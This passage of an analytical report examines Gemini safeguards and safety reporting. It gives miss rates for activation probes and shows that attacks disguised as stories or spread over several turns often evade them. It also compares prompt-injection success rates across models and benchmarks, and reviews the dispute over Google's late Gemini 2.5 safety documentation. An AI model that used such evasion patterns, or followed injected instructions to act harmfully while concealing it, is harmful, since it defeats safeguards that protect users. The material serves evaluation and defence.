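| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
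| Missed short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Because attacks are rare, even a 0.7% false-alarm rate can make most of the probe's alarms false. If one prompt in 10,000 is a plain request for help with an attack, then in a million prompts the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about 1.3% of its alarms would be real. This is why Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set the probe's threshold. It also suggests using the probe as a first filter. When the team sent only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5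 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error ranges overlap.

The paper overstates one result when it says that a variant of the probe outperforms all the language models. In its own results, that variant has a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The selected probe missed only 2.41% of known jailbreaks but 42.46% of the attacks disguised as stories. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to work each harmful request into a story, then had an automated grader check that the model's response was still harmful. Kramár and colleagues call this adaptive red-teaming, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each disguise in a single try, without feedback from the probe. That makes it a static attack by the definition used for injection, and someone who could test drafts against the probe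 might well do better. In an earlier version of the test, the team did revise attacks using feedback on whether they had worked, and found no significant gain. Even so, they acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, and made it generally available to developers on October 13. The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* describes three protections against cyber and biological misuse that work while the model runs. Smaller models screen the request and the conversation so far, activation probes check inside Argon for signs of dangerous knowledge, and a monitor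 can stop an agent mid-task.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on the coverage and adversarial robustness of its misuse safeguards. In general, coverage means whether safeguards respond correctly across the range of harmful requests they are meant to stop, and robustness means whether they still do so when someone tries to get around them. The probe results show why one number can't measure both, since the selected probe missed about five times as many short attacks when a story disguised them.

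The report also has a section on evaluating the severity of jailbreaks. A severity scale can distinguish a trick that extracts one vague answer from a universal jailbreak that gets detailed help with any request, which is far more useful to an attacker. A simple count would treat the two the same, but grading severity requires more judgment.

According to Future AGI, Google reported that violations on an adversarial stress test nearly halved compared with earlier Gemini models. This is another relative figure without a starting rate. Future AGI considers Argon still weak against requests that escalate over many turns on topics outside cyber and biological misuse. But Future AGI sells guardrails for such cases, and its main evidence is a 2024 paper on a much older Gemini model. It also notes that five adjustable content filters, including one for jailbreaks, have been off by default since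 Gemini 2.5. The protection in an app built on Gemini therefore depends partly on whether its developer turns them on.

For injection, there is an absolute figure. Future AGI reports Google's launch claim that Argon leads a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with an attack success rate of 0.7% across 15 adaptive attempts. It's unclear from this account how the attacker adapted, or whether 0.7% is the rate for each attempt or for all 15 together. The difference is large. If each attempt independently succeeds 0.7% of the time, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds with probability

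$$1-(1-0.007)^{15}\approx 10\%.$$

If 0.7% is the chance that any of the 15 works, a single attempt succeeds only about once in 2,000 tries.

### Comparing Gemini with other models

Gray Swan has also run a public competition, which gives the broadest outside comparison of Gemini with its rivals. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attack usually succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and its final response showed no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable, with an ASR of 8.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the least, with 0.5%. Attacks succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted, and against Claude in 13.

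Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, but no Google employees did. That is a reason for some caution, though participants saw only anonymized model names, so they couldn't single out Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasoned before answering, while most of the other models had reasoning turned off. This probably didn't hurt Gemini, because the one model tested both ways, Kimi K2, did better with reasoning on. Gemini was especially weak when operating a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks (16.2%), but it would have ranked last even without those scenarios.

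Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks and added Gemini 3 Pro to the models tested. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is probably more robust, but the comparison favors it because some of the attacks had been developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. The test was therefore purely static for the newer model.

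The same paper gives two ASRs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% and 45%. The first counts every attempt, including failed drafts, and the second starts from attacks that had already worked on some model. Google's own figure for this model is 63.8%, because it reports only the best trigger its search found. Nasr and colleagues, using AgentDojo, reached 30% or 100% depending on the attack. All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things, so comparing one of them for Gemini with another for a competitor could produce almost any ranking.

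Participants in the competition could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, so the attack success rate (ASR) depends on which attacks are counted. It is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submitted attacks. The attackers also knew the exact action they had to trigger. They knew the conversation too, which attackers in Google DeepMind's test did not.

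Developers' own reports differ just as much. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 0.33 on AgentDojo. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963, where higher is better, while Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on a browser agent. As VentureBeat points out, OpenAI tested known attacks on one type of access, whereas Anthropic's attacker adapted to the model in real time across 129 browser environments. Anthropic's higher failure rate is partly due to a harder test. Argon's 0.7% can't be ranked against any of these figures.

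A very low attack success rate does not mean that other attacks would fail. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, uses AgentDojo's default attack and warns that a result of 0.00% means only that no attack succeeded in those episodes.

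## The dispute over Gemini 2.5's safety documentation

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, saying it beat rival models on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The company published no model card that day and released the safety documents in stages over the next 12 weeks. In August, a group of UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking its promises, as TIME first reported.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since release |
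|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Google releases the "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card | 0 |
| April 16 | Google publishes a six-page card for the "preview" version | 22 |
| April 28 | Google adds a 17-page document with results on dangerous capabilities and a mention of unnamed external testers | 34 |
| June 17 | Google issues the technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family | 84 |
| August 29 | 60 UK lawmakers publish an open letter to Google DeepMind | 157 |

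Critics said Google published the model card late, included too little detail for anyone to check its safety claims, didn't name the outside testers, and didn't disclose whether governments had tested the model. All four criticisms are based on voluntary commitments Google had made in the two years before.

### What Google had promised

In July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), including one to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover safety evaluations, important limitations and the results of adversarial testing, though companies may withhold details of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish.

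A model is "within scope" if it is more powerful overall than any model already released. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. The benchmark results in Google's later model card support that judgment. Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one coding test and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on a test of factual knowledge, but it led on most of the others.

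The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) similarly calls for transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases", including the results of red-teaming.

Google and 15 other companies made a third set of promises at the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024 (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), the companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also promise to be open with the public about how they do this, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. The eighth commitment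 is to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks.

None of the three texts sets a deadline for publication. The White House text comes closest, since its introduction states that companies must establish that a product is safe before releasing it to the public, and that publishing the test results is part of that duty.

### Was the card late?

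Google's main defense was that the March version didn't yet need a model card. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said on April 3 that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. Google planned to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback, and publish the card at the production launch.

This is a weak defense. Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users a few days earlier, so the release wasn't limited. Google also published the card while it was still calling the model a preview, without waiting for the production launch. The benchmark results in the card came from the experimental version of March 25, which PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* describes as essentially the same model as the preview. So the experimental label can't have prevented Google from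 publishing a card in March.

The commitments don't support the distinction either. The White House text covers "public releases" and the G7 code covers "significant releases", and neither makes an exception for experimental ones. The Seoul text refers to "deploying" a model without defining the word. A trial with a few hundred invited testers might fall outside all three, but a free model that anyone can use is a public release on any ordinary reading.

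It is less clear whether Google broke a commitment by publishing 22 days later, because the texts don't say when a report is due. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson calling any suggestion that the company had reneged "inaccurate". Read literally, the White House promise is only to publish, and Google did publish. But most people would take a promise to report on each release to mean publishing at about the same time, when users can still act on the report. Google said it had finished the tests before the release, so it can't lean much on the argument that companies need a short grace period to avoid rushing their evaluations.

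Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, wrote on X that the late card and its missing results suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". If he was right, that would be far more serious than a late card, because all three texts call for testing before release. Google had already told Nolan and Kahn that it ran internal development and assurance evaluations before release. The card says the same but gives no dates. It describes the April preview, so "prior to release" could mean before April 16 rather than March 25, and outsiders can't tell from these documents whether Google finished testing before the March release.

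### Could readers check the safety claims?

Bankston called the card "meager", and he was right about the April 16 version. Its scores were relative, so readers couldn't tell how often Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave harmful answers. Google reported "low violation rates" in separate assurance evaluations but didn't give the rates. It also said specialist teams had tried to break the model, but it didn't report what they found, although the White House commitment specifically calls for the results of adversarial testing.

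Google replied that it planned to publish more detail in one technical report "per model family" once the 2.5 series was generally available, along with separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Google could therefore delay the detailed report for as long as it liked by keeping a model in preview, even with millions of people using it. Bankston also worried that Google would not publish separate results for versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity, even though fine-tuning can change a model's behavior a lot.

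The later documents filled some of the gaps. The April 28 update included the results on dangerous capabilities and, according to TIME, the conclusion that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. In June, *Gemini 2.5* gave absolute attack success rates for indirect prompt injection, which the April 16 card had not mentioned.

By the summer, readers could check how well the Pro model itself resisted three kinds of automated injection attack, but not how well Gmail or any other product did with its extra defenses on. There was less evidence on misuse. Readers could see how much the model might help an attacker, but not the absolute rates at which its safeguards failed against jailbreaks or blocked legitimate requests. Bankston's complaint was therefore more justified for misuse than for injection.

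### Who tested the model?

The April 16 card mentioned no outside testers. The April 28 update mentioned some but didn't name them, and PauseAI notes that the later technical reports didn't either. In August, Google told TIME that its outside experts had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

The facts aren't in dispute, but it's debatable whether they amount to a violation. Under the Seoul text, companies should explain how outsiders take part, but they aren't explicitly required to name them. *Gemini 2.5* described the outside testing in general terms, including how long it lasted and what access the groups had, which arguably satisfies a literal reading of the text. Naming the groups would still have been useful, because readers could then have judged their expertise and independence or asked them what they found.

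The charge about governments is stronger. In April, Nolan and Kahn asked whether Google had submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, or to its American counterpart. The question was obvious because the UK institute had received earlier Gemini models. Google didn't answer it in its statement.

PauseAI, an activist group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, considers this an explicit violation of the eighth Seoul commitment. The wording supports PauseAI's view, because the words "if at all" let a company comply by saying that no government was involved, but clearly not by staying silent. The exception for commercial secrets is in the seventh commitment, not the eighth. Google's best argument is again that there was no deadline and that it did eventually answer.

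Five months after the release, a Google spokesperson told TIME that the UK institute and other outside groups check the safety of Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5. Google also said it had given the institute the model only after March 25, so the institute's findings can't have influenced the decision to release the experimental version.

Even this doesn't clearly break the first Seoul commitment, which requires companies to assess risks before deployment but to consider outside results only "as appropriate". PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the spirit of that commitment. TIME also doesn't say whether Google gave the model to the US government, which is Google's home government under the Seoul text.

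### The lawmakers' letter

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, turned these complaints into three demands: that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and name the government agencies and independent groups that test each model, along with the test dates. The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. PauseAI's website now lists 63 signatories.

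The letter slightly overstates the delay, saying the card appeared a month after release when the gap was 22 days. Its demands are still sensible, because they would replace the vaguest parts of the commitments with something a reader could check. Google told Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*) that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul.

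Google wasn't the only company to fall short. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and it published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". xAI had published nothing for Grok 4 when the letter came out, at least a month after the model's release. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group focused on Google because Google DeepMind is based in London. These facts weaken any claim that Google was unusually bad, but they don't settle whether it kept its own promises.

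### Reports on later Gemini models

Google has since become more open about its testers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) publicly named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as partners in testing Gemini 3, the same three it had named to TIME only after the lawmakers' letter. It also published a separate report on dangerous capabilities for Gemini 3 Pro.

In July 2026, critics complained that Gemini 3.5 had no comparable report. They were partly right. Google DeepMind had published the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) in May, but it is short and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for many topics, including the model's known limitations. The larger Gemini 3.5 Pro had no report because Google hadn't released it. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, found that the flagship model was still unreleased on September 3.

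The Gemini 3.5 Flash card again gives its safety results relative to an earlier model, Gemini 3 Flash. Violations fell by 3.9 percentage points for text and 2.6 across multiple languages, and didn't change for prompts with images. Unlike the first Gemini 2.5 card, this one also gives a figure for unjustified refusals (+0.8). Google DeepMind warns that it has revised the tests and that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards, so readers can't add up the changes from one model to the next to see how much Gemini has improved since 2025.

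For dangerous capabilities, the card relies mostly on tests of a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model reached none of the critical levels in Google's Frontier Safety Framework, and Google judged that 3.5 Flash was not meaningfully more capable in the relevant areas. Google still ran extra cybersecurity tests on 3.5 Flash because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* likewise relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

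This is reasonable for capabilities, since a weaker model is unlikely to be dangerous if a stronger one isn't. But it wouldn't work for injection, where the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to hijack than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The safety section of the 3.5 Flash card has no injection figures, even though Google recommends the model for agents. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reports that Google later gave 3.5 Flash the ability to operate browsers and desktops. This also exposes the model to more text from strangers. The same article describes Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a restricted version tuned for cybersecurity. Bankston had worried about this kind of specialized model.

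With Gemini 4 Argon, Google came closer to what the lawmakers had asked for. It published a full safety and security report on October 13, 2026, the day it opened the model to developers generally. The report was late if the release was the launch to vetted cyber defenders 13 days earlier, but on time under the lawmakers' definition of release as public access. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Argon's card as "updated" on October 13, so an earlier version may have existed. The defenders also had what Kovacs calls guardrail-free access, so a report on the public model's misuse safeguards would have had little relevance to the version they were using.

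### What the law now requires

Bankston and Miller both concluded that voluntary promises weren't working and called for binding rules. California passed such rules in September 2025 with SB 53, which requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law addresses the timing of reports and much of the dispute over testers, though a developer could still describe the evaluators' role without naming them.

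Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Calling a model "experimental" would not be enough to exempt its release. Google would have to argue that it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to hundreds of millions of people mainly to evaluate it, which would be hard to believe. The early access to Argon is harder to classify, because the users were a small, selected group but were using the model for real security work.

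Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in 2025, developers provide more detail, but mostly to regulators. Developers of the most capable models give the EU's AI Office a report on severe risks by the time they put a model on the market. They have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce those risks. Both sets of rules focus on large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so a developer could probably comply with them without publishing an attack success rate for prompt injection.
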